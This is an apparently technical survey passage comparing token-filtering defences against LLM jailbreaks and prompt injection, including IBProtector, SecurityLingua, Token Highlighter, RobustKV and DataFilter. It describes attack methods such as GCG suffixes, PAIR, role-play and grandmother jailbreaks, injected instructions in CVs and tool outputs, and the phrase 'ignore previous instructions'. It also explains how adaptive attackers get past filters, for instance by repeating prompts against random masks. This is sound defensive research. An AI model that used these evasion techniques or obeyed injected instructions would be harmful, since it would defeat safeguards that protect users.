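No independent group appears to have repeated the original experiment on a newer model with an extractor trained for that model. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *EvoDefense*, where they compared IBProtector with their own defence. They trained one extractor on LLaMA-2-7B, using PAIR and GCG attacks on 80 requests from the HarmBench collection, and used it to protect seven other models, the newest from 2025. They then tested the protected models with recorded attacks on 320 other HarmBench requests.

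The last two columns show how often a judge model preferred the responses over those of an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions. All figures are percentages.

| Target model | PAIR success, undefended | PAIR success, IBProtector | Preferred, undefended | Preferred, IBProtector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 41.9 | 24.1 | 79.8 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.6 | 13.8 | 80.7 | 79.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 53.8 | 32.5 | 72.2 | 54.8 |
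| Mistral-7B | 52.2 | 41.6 | 92.6 | 71.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 96.8 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-chat | 13.1 | 5.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.6 | 18.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 |

IBProtector reduced PAIR's success on every model, but usually by less than in Liu and colleagues' original tests. GCG still succeeded 19.7% of the time on Vicuna-7B, compared with 1.7% on Vicuna-13B in the original tests. A smaller training set and an extractor trained for a different model probably explain part of the gap.

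IBProtector also degraded responses to ordinary prompts more than the benign answering rates suggested. The share of preferred responses fell by 17 to 21 points on three of the four open models. It fell much less on the closed models, perhaps because stronger models are better at working out what a damaged instruction meant.

AutoDAN's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 5.0% without a defense to 34.1% with IBProtector. Li and colleagues treat this as instability in the filter. However, in the same table the rate also rose to 37.8% with Self Defense, which only checks finished responses and so shouldn't be able to make an attack succeed more often. The undefended figure may come from a different set-up.

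On Qwen-7B and Llama-3-8B, all five attacks succeeded less often against IBProtector than against SmoothLLM, which edits text at random, and the judge preferred IBProtector's responses 23 and 35 points more often. This is the best available evidence that choosing which tokens to change works better than random changes, but the comparison is rough because the two methods also edit text in different ways.

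RA-LLM stopped more attacks than IBProtector in 17 of 20 comparisons on the open models, but its share of preferred responses was 20 to 34 percentage points lower. A drop that large is suspicious, because RA-LLM as published answers the unedited prompt unless it rejects it. Either RA-LLM rejected a great many harmless instructions, or Li and colleagues ran a different version. Semantic Smoothing stopped more attacks than IBProtector in 19 of the 20 comparisons, but it also had fewer preferred responses on every open model. On Gemini 3 Flash, IBProtector did better than Semantic Smoothing on both measures. PAIR attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time with IBProtector and 21.9% with Semantic Smoothing, and the shares of preferred responses were 94.4% and 92.7%.

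## Other filters that choose which tokens to remove

IBProtector uses the target model's responses to learn which prompt tokens to keep. Other defences select tokens by different criteria, and some remove tokens that others would keep. SecurityLingua picks out the user's request and deletes nothing. Token Highlighter weakens the tokens that most affect whether the model complies, whereas RobustKV deletes the tokens that receive the least attention. DataFilter uses the user's task to decide what to remove from text the user didn't write.

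### SecurityLingua

Li and colleagues at Microsoft built SecurityLingua from a small text encoder and a layer that labels each word "preserve" or "discard". The encoder reads up to 512 tokens at a time in both directions, so unlike IBProtector's extractor, it can consider a request at the end of a prompt when scoring the story that precedes it. SecurityLingua also averages the scores of a word's tokens and keeps or drops the whole word, which avoids fragments like IBProtector's "cker".

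The training data consists of 221,000 pairs of a prompt and a shortened version, about 122,000 of them harmless and 100,000 malicious. Language models produced the pairs either by extracting the phrase that stated the intention from a long prompt, or by adding context to a short prompt, which then served as the shortened version. GPT-4o refused to process 73.7% of the malicious prompts, so Mistral-Large processed nearly all of those, and an uncensored LLaMA-2 processed the last 0.7%. A matching program then labelled each word of the long version by whether it appeared in the short one.

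The relevant variable here is the user's intention, as described in text generated by another language model. The target model is not used in training, so one compressor can work with any model, including closed ones. The training data included about 80,000 harmless and 80,000 malicious pairs, all from WildJailbreak, so the two groups probably differ less in form than the trivia questions and jailbreak prompts used to train IBProtector.

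One quality check looks wrong as published. Li and colleagues discarded the 10% of pairs with the largest "alignment gap". They define this gap as the share of the short version's words found in the long version, minus the share of the long version's words labelled "preserve". Perfect labels that cut 100 words to 20 would give a gap of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, not the zero that the paper states, so the rule would discard the most heavily shortened pairs. Presumably both counts should be divided by the long version's length.

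In one example, a prompt asks the model to play a trader in a dystopian detective novel. SecurityLingua's compressor extracts "devise a theoretical plan for selling these illegal goods online". SecurityLingua then adds a sentence to the system prompt saying that the user wants this, and leaves the user's message unchanged.

This avoids the main drawback of deletion. If the compressor picks the wrong words from a harmless question, the model still receives the whole question. The added sentence contains no new information about the right response, so it can help only by making the prompt's information easier for the model to use.

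However, the adversarial text is still in the prompt. A GCG suffix still makes compliance more likely, and the defence works only if the added sentence outweighs that effect. SecurityLingua also copies the user's words into the system prompt, where the model may give them more weight than ordinary user text. The compressor can only copy words that are already in the prompt. In another training example, a prompt describes goods "not obtained through the legal process", which the language model shortened to "stolen goods". The compressor could not do the same, because "stolen" isn't in the prompt.

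Li and colleagues tested four attacks from the JailbreakBench collection on Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, handwritten prompts and a random-search attack, which combines a template with a suffix improved by trial and error. The baselines include Intention Analysis, which asks the target model to state the user's intention before answering, and a classifier that blocks suspected jailbreak prompts. In the table, the third column averages only the combinations of attack and model where the undefended success rate was above 4%. The last two columns are for GPT-4 on four sets of exam questions. All figures are percentages.

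| Defence | Attack success, all 12 combinations | Attack success, six harder combinations | Average exam score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 68.8 | 69.7 | – |
| Perplexity filter | 21 | 42.0 | 69.5 | 8.3 |
| Intention Analysis | 10 | 19.3 | 71.1 | 0 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 14.0 | 58.0 | 4.1 |
| Trained classifier | 6 | 9.0 | 68.6 | 2.1 |
| Erase-and-check | 4 | 8.2 | 69.3 | 3.8 |
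| SecurityLingua | 1 | 2.5 | 72.0 | 0 |

In the other six combinations, the attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time without a defence, so these combinations lower every average but provide little evidence about the defences. SecurityLingua also has the lowest attack success rate on the six harder combinations. It helps most clearly against random search, which succeeded 78% to 93% of the time on the undefended models and 3% to 5% with SecurityLingua.

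One of the easy combinations is PAIR on Llama-2-7B, where no attack succeeded even without a defence. In the IBProtector tests, PAIR's success rate on the same model was 67.5%, as measured by the phrase list. The two studies used different prompts, but the gap is another reason to distrust the phrase list.

Most of the rise in GPT-4's exam score comes from one set of maths problems, where its score rose from 50.5% to 57.5%. The scores must leave out refused questions, because the perplexity filter refused 5.7% of one set and still scored 96.1% on it. The scores therefore overstate how well GPT-4 does with defences that refuse questions, but SecurityLingua refused none.

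Exam questions don't test how the method handles harmless fiction about crime, which is the most likely false alarm. Extracting the "intention" from such a prompt could make a scene in a novel look like a plan for a real crime. The study also has no control that adds a fixed warning or randomly chosen words to the system prompt, so it's hard to tell how much of the benefit depends on extracting the right words.

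SecurityLingua adds 32 tokens on average, about 11% of the prompt's length, and 25 milliseconds of delay. SmoothLLM adds about 4,260 tokens, and erase-and-check adds about 9,000.

Training data seems to matter. The prompt that distracted LLMLingua-2, the general-purpose compressor, describes a dead grandmother who used to recite napalm-making instructions at bedtime. Li and colleagues report that SecurityLingua highlighted the request in the same prompt, but this is a single example rather than a measured comparison.

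### Token Highlighter

Successful jailbreak prompts often make a model begin with an affirmation such as "Sure, here's". Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, look for the tokens most responsible for this. They take a fixed opening $y$, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this.", and score each token by the length of a gradient:

$$\text{influence}(x_t) = \big\|\nabla_{e(x_t)} \log p(y\mid x_{1:n})\big\|_2$$

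The score estimates how much a small change in the token's embedding $e(x_t)$ would change the probability of that opening. The program multiplies the embeddings of the 25% of tokens with the highest scores by a factor $\beta$, which is 0.3 for Vicuna-7B and 0.5 for LLaMA-2-7B, and the model then responds to the altered prompt. Scaling the embeddings lets the program partially suppress a token, which a filter outside the model can't do, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

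Because the length of a gradient has no sign, a word that makes compliance less probable can score as high as one that makes it more probable, so the method could weaken "bomb" along with the suffix. This doesn't seem to happen in the examples Hu and colleagues describe. In a GCG prompt, every highlighted token was in the suffix. In prompts from TAP, an attack related to PAIR, the highlighted tokens included the role-play and an order to begin with "Sure". In plain harmful requests and harmless questions, they were mostly punctuation marks and words like "How" and "Please".

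The main test used 100 AdvBench requests and six attacks, and a trained safety classifier judged the results. On Vicuna, the average attack success rate fell from 73.0% to 14.2%. The best competing defence that also preserved response quality, a detector called Gradient Cuff, lowered it to 24.3%. Some smoothing defences stopped as many attacks or more, but they greatly reduced response quality. On LLaMA-2, all the competing defences brought attack success close to zero, so the results on that model are of little use for comparison.

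Hu and colleagues also ran a control that the IBProtector study lacks. They shrank the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, which left response quality almost unchanged but worked less well against attacks. This is direct evidence that choosing which tokens to shrink helps. A stricter control would also compare the two methods at equal damage to response quality. *Attention Slipping* (2025) instead matches defences on attack success rate. It tries three values of $\beta$ for Token Highlighter and picks the one whose attack success rate is closest to that of its own method.

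The effect of $\beta$ is abrupt. Hu and colleagues combined Token Highlighter with Self Reminder, a system prompt that tells the model to behave responsibly, and varied $\beta$ on Vicuna. The last column shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred Vicuna's responses to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Setting | Attack success (%) | Responses preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self Reminder alone | 42.7 | 68.4 |
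| With $\beta = 0.5$ | 36.2 | 65.3 |
| With $\beta = 0.4$ | 24.8 | 59.9 |
| With $\beta = 0.3$ | 2.3 | 53.6 |
| With $\beta = 0.2$ | 1.5 | 32.8 |

Nearly all the remaining attacks fail between 0.4 and 0.3. Below 0.3, attack success hardly changes but the responses become much worse, probably because the model can no longer interpret the weakened words.

### RobustKV and the opposite choice

RobustKV, a defence from 2024, removes tokens from the model's working memory. As a language model processes a prompt, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token in every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word of the response. The model uses these vectors to attend to earlier tokens, so deleting a token's vectors prevents the model from attending to that token for the rest of the response.

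RobustKV ranks the prompt's tokens by the attention they receive and deletes the lowest-ranked tokens' entries from the key-value cache. For a jailbreak to work, the text around the harmful request has to attract attention, which leaves less for the request because attention weights sum to 1. The lowest-ranked tokens should therefore be those of the request itself, and without them the model can't give a useful harmful answer.

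RobustKV and Token Highlighter can rank tokens the same way and still appear to contradict each other, because RobustKV deletes the lowest-ranked tokens while Token Highlighter weakens the highest-ranked. Suppose a GCG prompt has 20 request tokens and 20 suffix tokens, and both methods rank every suffix token above every request token. Token Highlighter weakens the 10 highest-ranked tokens, which are half the suffix, and leaves the request whole. If RobustKV deletes the lowest quarter, it removes half the request and leaves the suffix whole.

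| Defence | Request | Suffix | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBProtector | Keeps | Replaces | Model recognises the request and refuses |
| SecurityLingua | Keeps and repeats | Keeps | Model recognises the request and refuses |
| Token Highlighter | Keeps | Weakens | Model recognises the request and refuses |
| RobustKV | Deletes | Keeps | Model lacks the details to answer |

A filter can stop an attack by either keeping or deleting the request's words, because those words both show that the model should refuse and specify what a harmful answer would contain. If the filter keeps them, the model can refuse, but whether it does depends on its safety training. Deleting them relies less on that training but also removes the model's reason to refuse.

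With the expected response as the relevant variable, the bottleneck objective favours keeping the request, as in the earlier three-bit example. RobustKV in effect minimises information about the harmful answer instead. A defender couldn't simply combine the two methods, because weakening the suffix helps the model recognise a request that RobustKV would then delete.

The views are harder to reconcile for fluent attacks. *Attention Slipping* includes a PAIR prompt in which a secret agent has to persuade terrorists to hand over instructions for making a bomb. The words about the bomb are part of both the request and the plot, so removing either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tokens may not separate the attack from the request. Pratap and colleagues define a semantic jailbreak in these terms, as a fluent prompt that can't be neutralised by removing any compact set of tokens. If a prompt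 meets that definition, a filter can't stop it by removing a few tokens, whatever score it uses to choose them.

Deleting unimportant tokens can also make an attack stronger. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (2026) reports this for models that process both images and text, where developers prune tokens to save computing time. For example, suppose malicious tokens receive 10% of the attention and pruning removes tokens that received 60%. If the remaining tokens keep their relative proportions, the malicious share rises to 25%. Restoring some harmless background tokens lowered attack success by up to 62%. But *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) concludes that compression makes models more robust, so the effect may depend on which tokens a method prunes. RobustKV would also risk strengthening an attack whenever the tokens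 it ranked lowest were harmless filler.

### DataFilter and instructions hidden in data

DataFilter deals with prompt injections in text the user didn't write, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. The user's request is trustworthy, so a filter can use it to decide what is relevant. In an example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an employer asks for a summary of a CV that contains an instruction to call the candidate the best fit for the job.

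In bottleneck terms, the filter should preserve $I(Y;X_{\text{sub}}\mid U)$, the information that the filtered data $X_{\text{sub}}$ gives about the right response $Y$ once the user's task $U$ is known. For example, "Email the invoice to Anna" is part of the answer if the user asked for a to-do list, but not if the user asked when a flight leaves.

DataFilter fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to take the task and the data and write out a clean copy of the data, rather than optimising this quantity directly. Wang and colleagues built the training set from 19,000 ordinary instructions that came with data. They inserted the instruction and data from one example into another, often at a random position, and trained the model to reproduce the original data. They also included an injection-free copy of every example to teach the model to leave clean data unchanged.

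The inserted instructions were ordinary ones, so the filter couldn't learn to detect them by looking for dangerous topics. It had to detect that they didn't fit the task, or rely on phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which some of the simulated attacks contained. This design partly avoids the imbalance in IBProtector's training data.

Because DataFilter writes a new copy instead of applying a mask, it can add text as well as remove it. Early versions sometimes generated a continuation after deleting an injection, or repeated text endlessly. Wang and colleagues added a special end-of-data marker and training examples that end abruptly.

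They also trained a version that didn't see the user's task. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools, by deleting everything that looked like an instruction. But a filter can't tell which instructions are irrelevant without knowing the task, so it deleted many harmless ones too, which made the assistant less useful. For example, AgentDojo includes an email listing the week's tasks, which consists almost entirely of instructions.

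With the task included, DataFilter lowered the average attack success rate on three benchmarks from over 40% to 2.2%, counting only the most successful attack on each. When there was no attack, the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed fell from 81.4% to 79.4% with the filter. PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4.1 to find injections and then deletes them, had an average attack success rate of 5.9% and a task completion rate of 72.2% on AgentDojo. DataFilter added about half a second per task. It works poorly when the user's message is very long, so a developer may have to extract the request first.

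A filter may not need special training to do well on these benchmarks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the user's task and prompted it to clean each tool output. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attack success fell from 57.7% to 0%, though the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.0% to 74.1%. They concluded that the benchmarks' attacks are too weak. This makes DataFilter's low attack success rates less impressive, and its main advantage may be that it damages harmless data less.

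Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried filtering in the other direction, removing unnecessary details from what the assistant sends to its tools. This second filter alone reduced attack success to 18.2%. With both filters in place, the assistant completed only 58.4% of tasks when there was no attack, so the task failures caused by two careful filters can add up.

Knowing the user's task isn't always enough to tell whether the assistant should follow an instruction. *RAISED* (2026) describes a website that tells the assistant to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. The user never mentioned a code, but the assistant has to follow the instruction to finish the task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) judges an assistant against a reference model that never obeys untrusted content. This is a clear security standard, but by the reasoning in *RAISED*, a model that ignored all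 such instructions would fail at some legitimate tasks.

### Newer uses of the bottleneck, and evidence from deployment

No 2026 paper appears to use the information bottleneck to filter attacks out of prompts, retrieved documents or tool outputs. *JailMeter* applies it to responses instead. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) puts a cleaning module between an assistant and its tools, and *AgentSentry* (2026) removes hostile content from an assistant's context, but neither uses the information bottleneck.

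The closest recent use of the bottleneck is for privacy. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) deals with models that run partly on someone else's computer, whose owner might try to reconstruct the prompt from the vectors passing through it. With the defence, the attacker still recovered 88–99% of common words, but only 54–58% of sensitive ones, down from 85–89%. The bottleneck preserved words like "good" and "service" and scrambled names of cities and flight routes, even though it was given no information about which words were sensitive.

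This is useful for privacy but would be a serious fault in a jailbreak filter, much like the stop-word bias that Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid in IBProtector.

Wang and colleagues list successful prompt injections against deployed products, including Google Bard, Slack's AI assistant and web-browsing agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the published tests of SecurityLingua, Token Highlighter and DataFilter use benchmarks, not live traffic. *AgentSentry* was also tested only in controlled environments, and its case study used synthetic files. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* lets users examine suspicious prompts with Token Highlighter, which makes the method easier to adopt but doesn't show how it performs in a live service.

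Attacks make up a much smaller share of live traffic than of a benchmark, so the harmless tasks a filter spoils can outnumber the attacks it prevents. Suppose a service handles a million tasks, of which 1,000 contain an injection. If the AgentDojo results for one of the strongest attacks carried over, DataFilter would prevent about 420 successful attacks. It would also spoil about 20,000 harmless tasks, because the share of tasks completed on AgentDojo fell by two percentage points. That fall is only about two of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and could easily be chance, so the benchmark is too small to show whether the real loss would be 20,000 tasks or almost none.

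## Tests in which the attacker responds to the filter

Most tests of IBProtector use recorded jailbreak prompts written against undefended models, so the people who wrote them had no reason to make them survive a filter. A real attacker can notice that an attempt has failed, change it and try again. If a filter stopped 80% of attempts and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 99% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a request that fails once is more likely to fail again, so the actual rate has to be measured.

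*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks that adapted to each defence. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Two of the 12, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to keep a model focused on the user's task. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which over 500 participants broke the defences in every scenario tested, though the fixed attacks had broken them in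 none. None of the 12 defences is a bottleneck filter, so these figures don't measure IBProtector, but they show that a defence can stop nearly all recorded attacks and still fail against attackers who adapt to it.

### PAIR against the defended model

Liu and colleagues ran one adaptive test, in which PAIR attacked the defended models directly on 50 harmful requests. It could revise each prompt based on the models' responses to the filtered versions. PAIR ran for up to 20 rounds per request, trying three versions of the prompt in each.

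| Defence | Vicuna, attack success (%) | Vicuna, mean rounds | LLaMA-2, attack success (%) | LLaMA-2, mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 6.1 | 52 | 13.8 |
| SmoothLLM | 96 | 5.9 | 52 | 14.1 |
| RA-LLM | 90 | 6.4 | 58 | 13.3 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 86 | 8.4 | 44 | 14.3 |
| IBProtector | 52 | 15.6 | 36 | 16.2 |

On Vicuna, IBProtector did far better than the other defences in these tests. Semantic Smoothing had almost tied with it on recorded PAIR prompts, where the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time against Semantic Smoothing and 19.2% against IBProtector. Once PAIR could respond to the filter, its success rate against IBProtector rose to 52% (26 of 50 requests). With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 65%.

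The result on LLaMA-2 is much weaker. The fall from 52% to 36% is a difference of eight requests, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. IBProtector's lead over Semantic Smoothing is only four requests.

Liu and colleagues don't say how they counted failed attacks in the mean number of rounds, but the wide spread of the values suggests that they counted each failure as 20 rounds. If so, successful attacks on Vicuna took an average of 4.8 rounds without a defence and 11.5 with IBProtector, so the filter slowed even the attacks that worked. On LLaMA-2, the averages were 8.0 and 9.4, and most of the rise in the published mean comes from the extra failures.

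The test was also fairly undemanding. Liu and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as one that a red team adapts by hand to exploit a defence's weak points, but they used PAIR as a general-purpose attack and didn't specifically target the extractor. PAIR was also one of the two attacks in IBProtector's training data. The other was GCG, which they didn't run against the defended models.

The budget was small too, at no more than 60 prompts per request. A standard GCG run makes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. If PAIR were equally likely to succeed on every request in every round, its 52% success rate on Vicuna would rise to 77% after 40 rounds and 97% after 100. The real increase would probably be slower because some requests are harder than others.

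Nasr and colleagues wouldn't accept that a defence is secure just because it takes more computation to attack. They assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of GPUs doesn't offer the kind of security that encryption does. However, forcing the attacker to make more attempts may still help a service that watches for repeated suspicious requests. Luo and Han give this risk of detection as one reason for limiting the number of queries in their own tests. By that standard, IBProtector is useful on Vicuna, where PAIR needed many more attempts, provided the service notices them.

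### The precedent in image classification

Bottleneck training had already seemed to protect image classifiers, which attackers can fool with small changes to an image's pixels. By 2020, researchers had reported that classifiers trained with a bottleneck could resist such changes better than classifiers trained on attacked images, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary ones, but the reason was unclear. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues repeated the tests in 2021 with stronger attacks.

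A test on handwritten digits showed that the attack had missed damaging changes that existed. The attacker could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier with ten classes should then be right about 10% of the time, but some bottleneck models scored higher.

Attacks of this kind use the gradient to find pixel changes that increase the classifier's error. Where the error is nearly flat or very irregular, the gradient is unreliable, and the attack can miss a nearby image that the classifier would get wrong. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. Restarting from other random points makes the attack more likely to find such an image. With changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, enough restarts reduced the bottleneck models' accuracy to zero.

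On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a combination of stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of undefended models to zero. The best bottleneck model still classified 15.8% of the attacked images correctly, but results varied widely between models that differed only in their random seed. The stronger attacks removed much of the bottleneck's apparent robustness, and Korshunova and colleagues called their experiments inconclusive on whether it offers any real gain over an undefended model.

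They also built a toy problem in which it is obvious what information to keep. Each example has a label, $+1$ or $-1$, and two features. The first is a number between 0 and 10 for positive examples and between $-10$ and 0 for negative ones, so its sign always gives the label. The second lies between $-1$ and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of the first feature, which carries the full bit of information about the label. The second feature adds nothing once the first is known, and is fragile because a change of 1 is enough to reverse its sign.

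The trained model used both features anyway, so an attacker could fool it by shifting the second. Korshunova and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the training algorithm and the approximations in the objective, but don't identify the cause. Training a prompt filter with a bottleneck may likewise fail to make it rely only on a robust feature, even when that feature is sufficient. The extractor could rely on a prompt's style as well as the words of the request, and an attacker can change the style while keeping the request.

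The bottleneck did better on a second toy problem, in which one feature matches the label 95% of the time and 100 others are each weakly correlated with it. Averaging the weak features gives the right label about 99.9% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all with small shifts. The bottleneck model resisted this attack better than an ordinary classifier when it sampled its compressed version of the input at random during testing, but had no advantage when it used the average compressed version.

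### What carries over to a sampled mask

Obscured gradients can't explain IBProtector's published results, because PAIR doesn't use gradients and the recorded GCG suffixes came from attacks on the undefended models. The problem would arise if someone ran a gradient attack on the extractor and target model together. The true gradient of the drawing step is zero, which could leave the attack with no gradient to follow and make it fail even if the filter were easy to beat. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable in any case, and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text.

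Masking also protects the target model in a way that an obscured gradient doesn't, because a word that the filter has replaced can't affect the model, however much the attacker knows about the filter. But the attacker can look for another prompt whose important words the filter keeps.

The image research applies most directly to the random draw. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied image classifiers that add random noise to their calculations. They compared 16 noisy versions with the same networks without noise, using an ordinary multi-step attack and one that averaged the gradient over several random draws. All 16 noisy versions were more accurate than the noise-free networks under the ordinary attack but less accurate under the averaging attack.

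In one case, the network without noise correctly classified 50.9% of attacked images. Adding noise raised this to 60.6% under the ordinary attack but lowered it to 44.5% under the averaging attack. The noise made the attack harder to run without making the classifier more robust.

This defence had passed a widely used checklist of five warning signs of obscured gradients, such as one-step attacks working better than multi-step ones. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaging attack to the checks, though they warn that even this may not expose every case. The equivalent for IBProtector would be to judge each candidate prompt over many masks. An attack that tries each prompt with only one mask may discard a prompt that usually works, because that mask happened to make it fail.

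Random masks also give an attacker another chance each time they send the same prompt. If a prompt gets through 5% of the time and each attempt draws a new mask independently, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64%. Always using the same mask for the same prompt would prevent this, but a prompt that got through once would then get through every time, as long as the target model responded the same way. A test should therefore report the success rate both on one draw and over repeated draws.

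Korshunova and colleagues also point out that the bottleneck objective doesn't explicitly penalise errors on slightly altered images. IBProtector's loss likewise has no explicit penalty for errors on rewritten prompts.

### Evaluations of defences alone and in combination

Recent large comparisons of jailbreak defences have mostly left out bottleneck filters. Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, but no bottleneck filters. They grouped the defences into input guards (which block prompts), input modification (which changes prompts) and output guards (which check responses). They kept the options that did the least damage to ordinary answers and tested them against five attacks.

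Input modification did poorly by itself. The best single method, a reminder to behave responsibly, reduced attack success by 18.1% on average, and the best combination of two reduced it by 30.5%. But every method tested at this stage added text to the prompt. SmoothLLM, the only candidate that altered the user's words, had been left off the shortlist because of its answer quality. The results therefore don't show how well filters that remove or replace tokens work.

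Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different priorities. The losses in answer quality are averages over three models, and the delays are for a Llama 3.1 model.

| Priority | Defences | Reduction in attack success (%) | Loss of answer quality (%) | Change in response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, a reminder and three output guards | 97.4 | 9.2 | +2.16 |
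| Answer quality | Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6 | 7.8 | +0.48 |
| Low memory use | Two input guards | 86.7 | 9.6 | −0.02 |

The combinations also reduced attack success by 85% to 100% on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The combinations rejected between 1.2% and 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, whereas the models rejected none of them without a defence. A bottleneck filter would therefore have to improve on a strong existing set-up to be worth adding.

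These figures don't show how the combinations would fare against a determined attacker. Luo and Han chose attacks that had succeeded on undefended models, and acknowledge that this selection could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. One of the five attacks is called "Adaptive", but they ran it with a ready-made template and suffix.

Xu and colleagues let attacks refine their prompts using feedback from the defended model, which is closer to an adaptive test. They tried 13 attacks on five defences, none of which removes tokens from the prompt. The results depended heavily on the attack. On a Mistral model, Llama Guard, a trained safety classifier, reduced one attack's success by 99.4% but PAIR's by only 24.5%. On a Llama 3 model, it didn't reduce PAIR's success at all. A bottleneck filter tested only against PAIR could look much better or worse than it would against a wider range of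 attacks.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, list more than 40 defences, including SmoothLLM, Semantic Smoothing, erase-and-check and Token Highlighter, but not IBProtector. They propose judging defences on security, efficiency and harm to ordinary use. One of their security measures is the share of attacks that a defence labels safe. This measure doesn't suit a filter that edits prompts without labelling them, so a test would need another way to separate the filter's contribution from the target model's own refusals.

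*Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which presents a new defence based on the user's intention, uses IBProtector as one of its baselines. Such comparisons help show how IBProtector performs relative to other methods, but researchers seldom design an attack specifically for a baseline.

### What a convincing test would need

A convincing test would attack the extractor and target model as one system. It would include attackers with full access to both, others who see the model's output probabilities, and others who see only the text it produces. Nasr and colleagues describe all three kinds of access, and their results suggest using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers as well as gradients. The attackers should know how the filter works and have a large budget. Reporting success after 20, 100 and 1,000 attempts would show whether the filter stops attacks or only delays them.

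The test would also need about 150 requests in each group, three times as many as Liu and colleagues used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 52% to 36%. People should check the responses counted as successes, as Nasr and colleagues did, and check whether the responses counted as refusals are only failures to understand a damaged prompt.

These tests should also include the control with shuffled masks. The attacker would attack the original filter and the shuffled version separately, with the same budget for each. Comparing the number of attempts needed to beat each version would show how much the extractor's choice of tokens adds to the defense.
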